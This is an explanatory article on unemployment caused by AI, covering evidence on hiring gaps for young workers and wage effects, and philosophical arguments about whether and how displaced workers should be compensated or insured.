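# Unemployment caused by AI: what is owed to displaced workers and how to support them

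## Job loss from AI and what it costs workers

Unemployment caused by artificial intelligence (AI) is joblessness that results when employers use software for work they would otherwise pay people to do. Economists, philosophers, governments and AI companies disagree about how much has occurred, how much to expect, whether those who gain owe anything to the people who lose their jobs, and what kind of help works best. Proposals range from unemployment benefits and retraining to guaranteed jobs, a basic income and public ownership of shares in companies.

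Economists worried about unemployment caused by technology long before AI. In 1821 David Ricardo, the most respected British economist of his day, argued that machinery could cause lasting unemployment. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say answered that displaced workers would find other work once the market adjusted, and by the 1870s rising prosperity had persuaded most British economists that Say was right. The debate returned in the United States in the 1930s and the 1960s, both times after unemployment rose. Towards the end of each episode, a large federal study found no long-term unemployment from technology. Both studies also found that innovation was putting many people out of work in the short term, and advised the government to assist them.

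### Displacement, technological unemployment and exposure

Much confusion in this debate comes from treating three different terms as interchangeable. A hypothetical insurance company employs 100 claims clerks, whose work consists of five tasks: reading accident reports, entering the details in a database, checking the customer's cover, phoning claimants and settling disputes.

**Exposure** is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or is already doing. If an insurance company's 100 claims clerks each do five tasks, and a language model can handle three of them (reading, data entry and checking), the clerks' exposure is 60%. This does not mean that any of them has lost a job. The company might keep all 100 and settle claims faster, or it might cut its prices, sell more policies and need more clerks.

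**Displacement** means losing a job, or the work one would have been hired for, because of a change in technology, trade or demand and not because of one's own conduct. A company that dismisses 20 clerks because software does their work displaces 20 people. It also displaces 20 people if it instead leaves 20 posts empty as clerks retire, although the people it would have hired can't be identified. A clerk fired for fraud is not displaced, but workers whose office closes because customers have gone to a rival are, even if no one there has ever used AI.

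**Technological unemployment** arises when employers replace labour faster than anyone finds new uses for it. John Maynard Keynes, the British economist who popularised the phrase in 1930, thought it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". If the 20 clerks move into similar jobs within a few weeks, they have been displaced, but there is hardly any technological unemployment. If every insurer, bank and town hall lays off its clerks in the same year, faster than hospitals and building firms take on new staff, the former clerks stay out of work and unemployment rises across the labour market.

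Forecasts of mass job loss often start from estimates of how many workers are exposed to AI. *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice* (Greathouse, 2026) cites a 2025 study by the International Labour Organization, which put about a quarter of the world's workers in occupations at least partly exposed to generative AI. The study concluded that AI was more likely to change these jobs than to replace them.

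### How people lose work to AI

Layoffs are the most visible way workers lose jobs to AI, but so far the statistics show little sign of a wave of them. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Earlier measures of exposure covered only what a language model could do in theory. The paper's measure, called observed exposure, adds records of what people actually use the AI model Claude for, and gives more weight to uses that automate a task. Massenkoff and McCrory both work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so they have unusually good data, but their employer has a stake in the answer. It is also hard to prove that AI caused any particular layoff.

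A much larger effect seems to come from jobs that employers never fill. The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a paper by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025, revised August 2026). It uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll for about one in six US workers, to track employment by age and by how exposed each occupation is to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. The paper's headline result is that employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. About half of the gap comes from growth in the comparison group, so the 19% figure does not mean that one young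 worker in five has lost a job.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the gap among the young comes mainly from employers hiring fewer of them, with little change in how many leave or lose their jobs. The gap appears only in occupations where people use AI mostly to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising where they use it to help with the work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) suggest a reason in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the revision. Young people have been losing ground in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures, which language models also learn from. Older workers have been gaining in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and from colleagues.

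The ADP study presents its results as descriptive and does not claim that AI caused the gap. Some evidence points to AI, since the gap remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, and when the analysis controls for interest rates and for remote work. The gap has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Other evidence weakens the case for AI. The gap shrinks after accounting for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring point in the same direction but vary with the exact specification.

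Other researchers are split. The Stanford lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) lists a second study, by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, that also found a fall in junior employment. Johnston and Makridis, using US data up to 2024, found that employment had risen in more exposed sectors. McKinsey Quarterly reports an estimate by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that remote work, which makes novices harder to train, explains much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates. Massenkoff and McCrory found a weaker version of the Stanford result, a relative decline of 14% in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 start jobs in exposed occupations. They describe it as "barely statistically significant", and it could also be due to young people staying in their current jobs, changing career or answering survey questions inaccurately.

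The largest number in circulation, 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that former US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. Irwin and Brown (2026) summarise it in *1m+ missing jobs*. The researchers extended the 2005–2019 growth path of white-collar employment to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs, compared with an actual figure of about 31.9 million. They write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". This design is weaker than Stanford's because a trend line cannot separate the effect of AI from that of higher interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom, both of which the researchers name as possible causes. Their comparison between industries is more telling. In the year to June 2026,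 the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries where AI use is widespread, but it hardly moved across the broader economy.

AI can also lower the pay of people who keep their jobs. If software does the skilled part of a job, the employer can hire someone at lower pay or hold back the next raise. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in occupations with heavy AI use, with no detectable effect on employment. The loss was greatest among service workers (24.3%) and the lowest-paid quarter (10.7%), and absent among top earners. The paper estimates the total loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or roughly $4,800 each.

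The Stanford study found nearly the opposite, with employers adjusting through hiring while base pay stayed the same. The results may conflict partly because the Stanford figures follow pay within age groups and leave out bonuses, while Edlich and Slok compare whole occupations. It is also odd that Edlich and Slok find the steepest losses among service workers, since most of the other evidence finds the effects of AI in office work. Pay at the bottom of the US scale rose unusually fast during the labour shortage after the pandemic, and the end of that shortage could look like an effect of AI when pay is compared before and after 2023. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an investment firm. Wage compression from AI is plausible, but one study of this kind does not establish it.

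These figures barely capture the losses of freelancers, whose clients send fewer commissions or offer less for each. No employer ends a job in these cases, and payroll records leave out the self-employed. This gap matters a good deal for translators, illustrators and other creative workers.

The strongest evidence that AI has so far had little effect on workers' pay and hours comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked large surveys on the use of AI chatbots to government records of each person's pay and hours. The surveys, described in an earlier version titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes over time among people or workplaces that adopted chatbots with changes among those that did not (a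 difference-in-differences method). They found no effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates rule out effects larger than 2% after two years. The same was true for heavy users, workplaces that invested a lot, and early-career jobs. Yet most employers in these occupations had adopted chatbots, workers reported being more productive, and new tasks such as checking AI output had appeared. Some chatbot users moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to change average earnings.

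The Danish result is hard to reconcile with a 19% gap in the United States. Timing explains some of the difference, because the Danish estimates stop two years in and the American gap has widened since. It can't explain all of it, because the American gap had already reached 15% by mid-2025. Danish employers may have responded differently, and part of the American gap may have nothing to do with AI. Most of the evidence fits the view that US employers have cut back on hiring beginners in exposed occupations, that AI accounts for some unknown part of this, and that mass layoffs have not happened.

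### Why the overall unemployment rate looks normal

The US unemployment rate fell by a tenth of a point in November 2026 to a low 4.0%, but for what economists call the wrong reason (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The labour force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one, shrank by about 178,000 that month and by a million over the year. Someone who gives up looking, or who goes back to college because no one is hiring, is no longer counted as unemployed. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000. Analysts disagreed about how to read the jobs report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", arguing that almost everyone who wants work already has it.

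That and the Stanford result can both be true, because young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. Suppose a country has a labour force of 100 million, including 4 million unemployed people and 3 million young people in exposed jobs (invented figures again), and employment in that young group falls by 11%, or 330,000. If all 330,000 keep looking and find nothing, the unemployment rate rises from 4.0% to 4.3%. If half take other jobs, a quarter go back to studying and a quarter keep looking, it rises to about 4.1%, which is within the normal variation from month to month. Job growth elsewhere also hides the change. According to Irwin and Brown, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

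In its policy framework for AI and work, Anthropic (2026) uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger for government action. It warns, however, that a 5% rate can look normal while people are changing jobs faster than they can adapt, and that pay and security can worsen for those who stay employed. It recommends also tracking labour force participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of national income.

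### What losing a job costs

The period without a wage is often the smaller part of a displaced worker's loss. Researchers at the bank Goldman Sachs found that workers displaced by new technologies had lower earnings and less secure jobs over the following decade than workers who were never displaced, according to a summary by the consultancy Whiteboard Advisors. Because the study followed workers for ten years, it covers only people displaced by earlier technologies, before generative AI existed. It probably also overstates the damage somewhat, because the comparison group includes only workers lucky enough to avoid displacement for the whole period.

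In an invented example, a claims clerk earning $50,000 a year spends six months out of work and then takes a job at $40,000. If the pay gap never closes, the clerk loses $25,000 during the search and another $95,000 over the next nine and a half years, for a total of $120,000, or 2.4 years of the old salary. Only about a fifth of that loss comes while the clerk is unemployed. If the gap closes steadily and is gone by the end of that period, the total is still about $72,500.

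Whether a displaced worker's new job pays less depends largely on how much of their old skill carries over. A hospital will not pay a clerk for knowing one insurer's procedures. If AI replaced the clerk, other insurers may not pay for that knowledge either, because they can buy the same software. This is a reason to expect job loss from AI to cost workers more than the failure of one badly run firm, whose staff can take their skills to a competitor.

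Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey forecast, that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations may need to change jobs over the next decade, with a range from 6 to 16 million. Only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the lower two fifths of the pay scale, among office support staff, shop workers and drivers, who generally have less in savings. These projections cover automation and other long-run trends as well as AI.

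People at the start of their careers have no previous salary to lose, but they may miss out on a first job and what they would have learned in it. If Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right that experience currently protects older workers, graduates who cannot get junior jobs also miss the chance to gain that protection. In *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, Irwin and Brown report researchers' warning that young workers could lose the experience they need to advance as AI takes over routine entry-level tasks. No one has yet followed these young people for long enough to know whether they catch up.

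## Whether the gains from automation create a duty to compensate

The claims clerk in the last example loses $120,000 over ten years, and some of that money ends up with the insurer and its customers. One argument for helping displaced workers is that the people who gain from automation gain enough to cover such losses, so they should cover them. Economists and philosophers have mostly debated this argument over free trade, where cheap imports raise national income and close factories, but it applies to automation with few changes.

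### Compensation, relief and damages

**Compensation** puts people back in the position they would have been in without a loss. In a chapter of Chapman's *Compensatory Justice* (1991), the political philosopher Robert Goodin calls compensation "profoundly conservative" for this reason. If a clerk's pay falls from $50,000 to $40,000 a year, compensation for the lost pay is $10,000 a year.

**Relief of need** brings people up to some minimum, whatever put them below it. A clerk whose household lives comfortably on $40,000 would get no relief, while someone who has never had a job might get a lot. **Damages** are what a wrongdoer owes a victim. A clerk could claim them if the employer broke the employment contract, but not if the employer lawfully replaced the clerk with software.

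Compensation does not always require a wrongdoer. Goodin points to workers' compensation for injuries on the job and to New Zealand's broader accident scheme, both of which pay regardless of fault. In a case invented by Joel Feinberg, a backpacker breaks into a stranger's cabin to save his own life. The break-in is justified, yet many people think he still owes the owner for the damage. Someone who wants compensation for automation can therefore accept that the employer did nothing wrong. But the backpacker damaged another person's property, and it is much less clear that a job belongs to the person who does it.

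### The argument and the Kaldor-Hicks test

The compensation argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Automation makes society richer.
2. The gain depends on a change that imposes heavy losses on a few people.
3. Those who gain can make the losers whole and still be better off.
4. People who gain from a change that imposes heavy losses on others should make good those losses if they can do so and still come out ahead.
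5. So those who gain from automation should compensate the workers who lose.

People who make the argument often leave out the fourth premise, which is the only moral one and causes most of the disagreement.

Suppose new software saves firms and their customers $10 million a year and costs 100 workers $40,000 a year each, or $4 million in total. The winners could repay the workers in full and keep $6 million. The software therefore passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, which a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, even if they pay them nothing.

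If the winners do pay, some people are better off and no one is worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. If they don't, and the savings are spread evenly over 200,000 customers, each customer gains $50 a year and each worker loses 800 times as much. The result of the test is the same in both cases, and would be the same if all the savings went to one shareholder or if the 100 workers were the poorest people in the country. Passing the test shows that the winners can afford to compensate the losers, which is the third premise, but not whether they should.

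Some defenders of free markets agree that the test proves little. Donald Boudreaux, an economist at George Mason University, calls the usual textbook case for trade, which rests on the test, "sophomoric utilitarianism". In Econlib's *Trade Has No Losers* he writes that the textbooks have no good answer to a sceptic who asks why some people may gain at other people's expense.

Steven Landsburg, an economist at the University of Rochester, addresses this in a reply to a reader of his blog post *Trading in Fallacies* (The Big Questions, 2016). He argues that if a society always chooses the policy with the larger total gain, then over a great many choices almost everyone will end up better off than under any other rule that treats people alike, because a typical person loses from some changes but gains from many more.

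How well gains and losses from automation even out across workers depends on their size and frequency. Suppose there are 100,000 workers and a long series of changes. Each change gives every worker $100, but 100 workers picked at random lose their jobs, at a one-off cost of $40,000 each. After 1,000 changes, the average worker has gained $100,000 and lost $40,000, but about 8% of workers have lost their jobs at least three times and are worse off overall. After 10,000 changes, hardly anyone is worse off, but the average worker has lost ten jobs. Few careers are long enough for gains and losses to even out in this way.

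Job loss from AI isn't random either. Software that can do one clerk's work can do most clerks' work, so a clerk who has lost one job to it is more likely than a surgeon to lose another. The occupations McKinsey forecasts will decline are also mostly low-paid. Landsburg's reply works best for small, scattered losses, but the compensation argument is about large, concentrated ones.

### Testing the claims about gains and losses

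Automation generally makes society richer, but not necessarily in every case. Suppose software costs $45,000 a year and replaces a clerk who earns $50,000. The employer saves $5,000. If the clerk's next job pays $40,000, the clerk loses $10,000, and the employer and clerk together are $5,000 worse off. The employer will still buy the software because it doesn't bear the clerk's loss. A profitable change can therefore fail the Kaldor-Hicks test. In that case the compensation argument does not apply, although the clerk's complaint is, if anything, stronger.

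The second premise holds when employers use AI to replace labour, since much of what they save is the wages they no longer pay. It fails when they use AI to help staff do more, because employers may then gain without displacing anyone. It also fits poorly with the fall in hiring of young people, because compensation restores people to the position they were in before a loss, and a graduate who was never hired has not lost a job. The argument for compensation is strongest when an employer lays off an experienced clerk, which so far seems to be the less common case.

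In Uneasy Money's *What's so Great about Free Trade?* (2016), the economist David Glasner accepts that the gains from trade are large enough in principle to cover lost wages. But he doubts that governments could organise the payments in practice, or that money can make up for the demoralisation of losing a job. In the invented example, the winners could pay each worker up to $100,000 a year before their own gain disappeared. If a worker would need more than that to feel as well off as before, the change fails the test once all the losses are counted. If no sum would be enough, full compensation is impossible. Partial compensation would still be possible, and doubt about full compensation is no reason to pay nothing.

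### The competition objection

The main objection to the moral premise is that people constantly impose losses on each other by competing, and nobody thinks they should pay for them. Landsburg (2008), in *What to Expect When You're Free Trading*, asks whether you should compensate your local pharmacist when you find the same shampoo cheaper online, your old landlord when you move to a cheaper apartment, or the diner next door when you eat at McDonald's. In his later post he adds the company that made electric typewriters, which lost its customers to the personal computer.

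In all these cases the buyers gain, the seller loses, and the buyers together could often repay the seller and still be ahead. The moral premise as it stands would require them to do so, which almost no one believes, so it is too broad. Boudreaux argues that nothing is due because a worker has no property right in a job and a shopkeeper has none in the customers, whereas a mugger takes something that belongs to the victim. In his view, losing a job or customers is a risk of taking part in a market economy and gives no claim to repayment.

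Some of Landsburg's other comparisons are weaker. He asks whether society must compensate bullies when schools get tougher, or slaveholders after emancipation, but these people lost something they should never have had. Goodin's account of compensation excludes such losses, because a thief can't reasonably expect to keep the loot, nor a monopolist the profits of a privileged position. Someone who has spent twenty years checking insurance claims and loses the job hasn't suffered a loss of that kind.

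The shopping cases also concern what one buyer owes one seller. A policyholder who saves $50 a year has no duty to send a cheque to a former clerk, but society as a whole may still owe the clerk something. Governments have compensated workers who lost their jobs through changes in public policy. Goodin's examples are laws that liberalised trade, deregulated airlines and extended national parks. In a separate essay, *Theories of compensation*, Goodin (2010) distinguishes policies that are permissible without compensation, such as closing an unsanitary restaurant, from policies that are permissible only with it. The competition objection places automation in the first group, so defenders of compensation have to explain why it belongs in the second, with airline deregulation and the extension of national parks.

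### Four replies

One reply to Landsburg is that losing a career is much worse than losing a customer. That is true, but a shopkeeper can also lose everything to a better shop. If a large loss creates a claim to compensation, the ruined shopkeeper has one too, and defenders of this reply should say so. They can reasonably accept a rule that covers heavy losses from economic change in general. It would exclude the everyday cases that make Landsburg's examples so persuasive, because those losses are small. One of Landsburg's readers adds that losses concentrated in one place can grow as crime rises, owners abandon property and neighbours become too poor to help each other. That is a reason for public spending on the area even if no individual there has a right to compensation.

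Goodin gives a different reason why suddenness matters. People make long-term plans on the reasonable assumption that settled conditions will last, and it is good that they can make such plans and carry them through. Prompt and complete compensation lets them carry on when something unexpected happens. On this view, compensation is due when people had no reason to expect a change, or had good reason to expect it would not happen. Goodin thinks this explains why governments guarantee bank deposits but not shares, since everyone knows that shares can fall.

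The main question is whether workers could reasonably expect their jobs to last or knowingly took a risk. Someone who trained for office work in 2005 had little reason to expect that software would be able to write letters and read contracts within twenty years, whereas someone who starts the same training in 2026 has been warned. Goodin's argument therefore gives older workers a strong claim to compensation and new entrants a weak one. Boudreaux's best counter-argument also depends on whether workers could foresee the risk. He argues that employers have to pay more to fill jobs that workers know are risky, so those workers have already been compensated. But wages can include a premium only for risks that people can foresee, and those who trained before language models existed could not have asked for one.

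Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher who replies to Goodin in the same volume, thinks compensation schemes are justified by meeting basic needs and promoting autonomy as well as by protecting people's plans. The first two reasons also apply to the graduate who never got a first job. But they apply equally to people who have lost nothing, so they are closer to reasons for relief than for compensation.

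**Legitimate expectations.** Another reply is that society led workers to expect secure careers. The political philosopher Alexander Brown has the most developed account of when an expectation creates a duty. In his *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations*, a legitimate expectation is a justified belief that someone will do something and ought to do it. On other accounts, an expectation is legitimate because it rests on law, is just, or has the backing of a legitimate authority. On Brown's account, it is legitimate if a public agency took on responsibility for the matter and was then responsible for creating the expectation. The agency may have created it deliberately, carelessly or even by accident, for example by granting a benefit year after year. It then has a duty to do what it led people to expect, though other considerations can outweigh that duty. In a book on the subject, Brown argues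 that agencies that fail in this duty should pay for the losses they directly cause. In an earlier article, *Justifying compensation for frustrated legitimate expectations*, he looks for the moral basis of this liability, which is an established part of administrative law in Europe.

Brown's theory does little for most displaced workers. It covers expectations about what public agencies will do, but the clerk's expectation was about insurance companies, and no agency undertook to keep them hiring. Landsburg considers a version of the argument that fits trade better, in which decades of government tariffs led factory workers to count on protection. Few governments have had a comparable policy of protecting office workers from software, so the argument is weaker for AI than for trade.

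**Skills acquired on public advice.** People have a stronger claim when a government has told them what to train for. Suppose a state employment agency urges people to become medical coders, promises a job placement to everyone who finishes the course, and then cancels the placements because hospitals have switched to AI. The graduates have a claim under Brown's theory, because the agency broke a promise about something it controlled. If the agency had only predicted that demand would stay strong, the theory would not apply, because the agency does not control demand. The agency could still be at fault if it knew the forecast was out of date and said nothing.

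Either way, the claim differs from the one in the compensation argument. It is a smaller claim, made against the agency, and it would hold even if automation made nobody richer. A student who spent $15,000 and a year on the course can ask to be compensated for both, and perhaps for the value of the placement, but not for a lifetime of coder's wages. The reply succeeds for an identifiable minority, who are in effect asking for damages.

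**Fairness in shared practices.** The philosopher Aaron James gives the reply with the widest reach. His *Fairness in Practice* (2012) treats international trade as a practice that countries jointly maintain to raise their national incomes. The countries that write its rules must be able to justify them to the people who live under them. James concludes that compensation and social insurance are part of the "fair price" of free trade. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' account of the book sets out his three principles. No one should be worse off through trade than in a society closed to it, trading countries should share the gains equally, and so should the citizens of each country, unless there is a special reason for inequality.

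The same idea applies to automation. Laws on property, contracts and dismissal let employers replace staff with software, and a society keeps those laws partly because they make it richer. If the laws exist for everyone's benefit, people who lose their jobs under them can object to getting nothing in return. This also answers the shopkeeper case. The shopper owes the pharmacist nothing, because both are following the rules, but the rules should include some protection for people who do badly under them, including pharmacists.

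James's first principle, Collective Due Care, is the one closest to compensation. It judges whether trade has harmed someone by comparing their life with how it would have gone if their country had closed itself to trade, perhaps gradually, around the time they were born. In *The regulation of harm in international trade*, Barry (2014) argues that no one can make this comparison with any confidence, and that it would give the wrong answers even if they could. Suppose a Mexican corn farmer lived decently before the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and now struggles to make ends meet. If he would have been poorer still in a closed Mexico, trade has not harmed him in James's sense, and he is owed nothing under this principle. James's other principles would give him a share of the gains, but it might not cover his loss. In *Critical Fairness in Practice*, Risse and Wollner (2013) also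 doubt that a closed economy can serve as the benchmark.

The same problem arises for automation. A 45-year-old clerk who loses her job is probably still better off than she would be in a country that stopped adopting new technology in the year of her birth, thanks to advances such as better medicine and cheaper food, but she is much worse off than she was last year. Barry would drop the closed-society baseline and judge trade policy like any other policy, by how it distributes benefits and burdens compared with all the feasible alternatives. He points out that governments build roads and reform schools without treating everyone who loses as having a claim. That seems the better way to use James's idea. It supports sharing the gains from automation fairly and weakens the case for repaying each worker's exact loss. *Making Free Trade Fair* attributes a similar view to Kurjanska and Risse,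 who hold that workers hurt by trade have a claim to general economic support in times of need but not to subsidies that would make up for their losses.

### Whether workers have already gained

Landsburg and Boudreaux also argue that workers who lose their jobs have already received their share of the gains. Landsburg calls it "fundamentally churlish" for workers to blame trade for the loss of one job when it has raised them above subsistence since birth. He asks what they would owe for the benefits of trade if the world owed them for the losses. Boudreaux counts people as losers from trade only if they would have had a better life in a society without any trade, and he applies the same test to workers who lose their jobs to labour-saving technology.

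This argument uses the closed-society baseline again, this time as a reason to pay nothing. Suppose earlier automation raised the incomes of both the clerk and the insurer's customers by $20,000 a year. The new software then costs the clerk $10,000 and gives each customer $50. The earlier gain is real, but the clerk and the customers received it equally, so it can't explain why the clerk should carry the whole cost of the next step.

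One of Boudreaux's readers objected that a mugging victim has still suffered a loss, even if she is better off overall than she would be in a police state strict enough to prevent all muggings. Boudreaux replied that the victim owned her purse, but the worker did not own the job. If this reply is right, the argument depends entirely on the claim about ownership, and the past gains add nothing to it.

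### Rawls and Nozick

We may be able to answer this question without agreeing about fairness. Nye (2020), in *Technological Displacement and the Duty to Increase Living Standards*, argues that the main political philosophies of left and right both require action against technological displacement. He uses John Rawls to represent the left and Robert Nozick to represent the right. Rawls held that social and economic inequalities are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Nozick held that people are entitled to whatever they acquired without violating anyone's rights or received through voluntary exchange, and that the state may tax them only to protect such rights. He also held that victims of past violations are entitled to have them put right.

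The Rawlsian half of the argument is that displacement has pushed down the pay and prospects of low-skilled workers, who are among the worst off, so a society that follows Rawls must act to raise their living standards. This argument succeeds, but it supports helping the worst off rather than compensating the displaced. A displaced lawyer who still earns more than most people would get nothing, and a poor person who has never worked would have the same claim as a poor person whose job went to a machine. Nye asks only for higher living standards and does not claim that workers should get back what they lost.

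Nye offers three arguments to followers of Nozick, the first of which is about past injustice. Many poor workers descend from people who suffered enclosure, slavery or the theft of their land, and Nye thinks they would probably not face destitution otherwise. Nozick's own theory requires the repair of past wrongs. Nye admits that no one can trace who gained and who lost, but argues that taxing the well-off would still do more expected justice than injustice. A follower of Nozick can reject this step because it means taking property from people without showing that they hold it unjustly. Ellen Frankel Paul, writing in Chapman's collection, argues that compensation breaks down in this situation, when the injuries are so many and so old that no one can tell victims from wrongdoers. In any case, the victims' descendants would have this claim whether or not AI had taken their jobs.

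Nye's second version is that governments paid for much AI research out of taxes, and on Nozick's view taxes for anything beyond a minimal state are theft, so the workers who paid them deserve restitution. But they would get back their tax, perhaps with some of the profit made from it, and so would everyone else who paid. High earners, who paid the most, would be owed the most, so this would be a poor way to help displaced clerks.

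The second argument starts from John Locke's condition that anyone who takes unowned things must leave enough for others. Nye imagines a shipwrecked man who reaches an island first, claims all of it, and lets the other survivors ashore only if they agree to terrible terms such as slavery. To rule this out, he adopts a "sufficiency proviso", under which people whose wealth goes back to an acquisition that left others without the means to escape destitution must provide those means if they easily can. Nye credits the proviso to later writers and not to Nozick, so someone who accepts only Nozick's three principles can reject it. It also requires only enough to escape destitution, so a clerk who now earns $40,000 has no claim under it.

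The third argument is that greenhouse gas emissions harm people without their consent, that even libertarians allow force to prevent such harm, and that a tax-funded programme of green building and farming would also create jobs for displaced workers. If the argument works, it justifies the programme on climate grounds. Nye accepts that the jobs are a side effect, and the argument would equally support a cheaper way to cut emissions that employed no one.

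So the Nozickian half of Nye's argument fails as presented. With the proviso, it supports relief for the destitute, but without the proviso, a follower of Nozick has no reason to treat losing a job to automation differently from a shop losing customers to a better one.

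## Job loss as a risk to insure against

One case for supporting displaced workers treats displacement as bad **brute luck**, meaning misfortune that a person did not choose to risk. On this view, society owes displaced workers whatever insurance cover they would have bought against it, given a fair chance. The argument does not depend on anyone having wronged the workers, and it avoids the objection that workers do not own their jobs, which the compensation argument struggles to answer. The political philosopher Tom Parr develops it in *Automation, unemployment, and insurance* (2022), building on a theory of the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin.

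### Support without a view of the good life

Parr thinks a liberal government may not justify retraining and job creation by arguing that work is good for people, even if it is. Three claims each look plausible but conflict: governments should protect freedom of thought and conscience, they may justify their power by any sound reason, and citizens should be able to understand and accept the justification for the rules that bind them. People who think freely reach different views of how to live, so some will reject even sound reasons that depend on one such view. Parr follows Rawls in giving up the second claim. A government that ranked employment above leisure, or above unpaid care for a parent, would be relying on a view that some reasonable citizens reject. Readers who would rather keep the second claim can defend job programmes directly, on the ground that work is good for people.

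Rawls's difference principle, his rule about inequality and the least advantaged, seems to stay within this limit. Rawls measures advantage in "primary goods" that everyone presumably wants, such as income and wealth, or positions of authority and responsibility, and a clerk who loses a job loses both income and a position of responsibility.

Parr's difficulty is that the principle gives no way to weigh these goods against each other. Suppose a government could spend $100 million either on moving 5,000 former clerks into new jobs or on raising the benefits of 50,000 people by $2,000 each (invented figures). An official who knew both results exactly would still have to decide how many dollars a job is worth. Philosophers call this the **index problem**. Richard Arneson raised it against Rawls's principle in general, and Parr thinks it is especially serious here because a job brings several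 primary goods at once.

Martin O'Neill, another political philosopher, would let the legislature set the weights. Parr objects that a vote can make a policy legitimate without making it just, then offers O'Neill a better defence. Two options may be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. A society that chooses one commits itself to it and so has a reason to stick with it, just as someone who takes up the piano instead of the violin has a reason to practise the piano. Parr likes this defence but sees no reason why voting should settle only cases where the options are on a par. If it settles other cases too, voters who misread the evidence could make an unjust policy just. A defender could appeal instead to how people would have voted without factual mistakes, but that is close to asking what insurance they would have bought.

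### The fair insurance market

Dworkin imagines a disease that strikes at random after age forty, in a community where everyone is still under forty and wealth is fairly distributed. If everyone can buy insurance against it at market rates, some will buy a lot and some none, and Dworkin thinks the resulting inequalities are fair. According to *Dworkin and the Social Safety Net* (2023), a set of Pomona College course notes, he applies the same reasoning to underemployment and describes the welfare state as a kind of social insurance.

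The market has to meet four conditions:

- Everyone has the same sum to spend on insurance.
- Every insurer offers the same policies to everyone on the same terms, in words the buyers can understand.
- Buyers know the average risk but not their own.
- Buyers and insurers both know what each policy costs and what it does.

No real market is like this, so a government has to estimate what people would have bought, usually by asking what the average person would have chosen. It then collects the premiums as taxes and pays the claims as benefits. Dworkin calls this **hypothetical insurance**.

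Suppose each of 10,000 workers has a 2% chance each year of losing $30,000 through displacement. The fair annual premium is 2% of $30,000, or $600. The pool collects $6 million a year and expects 200 claims, which cost $6 million. If the job losses are independent of each other, the number of claims will fall between about 170 and 230 in nineteen years out of twenty, and a modest reserve will cover the years with more claims than expected.

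If people insure only half the loss, the premium falls from $600 to $300 and a displaced worker bears the remaining $15,000. Many would choose this, since full cover costs more and leaves claimants with less reason to look for a new job. If the risk of job loss triples from 2% to 6%, the premium for full cover triples to $1,800. As job loss approaches certainty, the premium approaches the full $30,000 loss, and buying insurance becomes equivalent to saving.

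The pool may be unable to cover its claims if all the workers lose their jobs at once. Suppose the 2% is now the yearly chance of a single event that eliminates all 10,000 jobs. Each worker's risk is the same as before, and so is the calculated premium. But the event would produce $300 million in claims, equal to fifty years of premiums, and there is a 63% chance that it happens before the fund has collected that much. If it happens in the tenth year, the fund can pay each worker only $6,000.

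### What people would buy

Parr argues that hypothetical insurance suits technological unemployment because the risk depends heavily on skills, and skills depend on talent, family, school and neighbourhood, which nobody chooses. People want a job mainly for the income, so they would first buy unemployment benefits funded by income tax. But nearly everyone also values work for things cash can't replace, such as practising a difficult skill, the company of colleagues and the approval of customers. Parr therefore expects most people to pay as well for retraining and for economic policies that create jobs, but not for a tax on automation at the present pace of change. He regards this as the minimum that justice requires, and thinks concern for people's self-respect may justify more.

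This solves the index problem, because the buyers decide what a job is worth compared with cash. The government also avoids arguments about the good life, since it need only claim that most people would have paid for a way back into work. Recent proposals often combine the same two kinds of help. For example, *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes a scheme in which trade unions would run both jobless benefits and retraining.

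Parr's conclusion about retraining depends on whether retraining works. Buyers in a fair market know what each policy does. Suppose a course costs $5,000 and raises a displaced worker's chance of a new job by ten percentage points. An informed buyer would prefer the $5,000 in cash unless a new job was worth at least $50,000 to them. If the course raised the chance by only two points, the job would have to be worth $250,000, and few people would buy.

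### When people would have chosen differently

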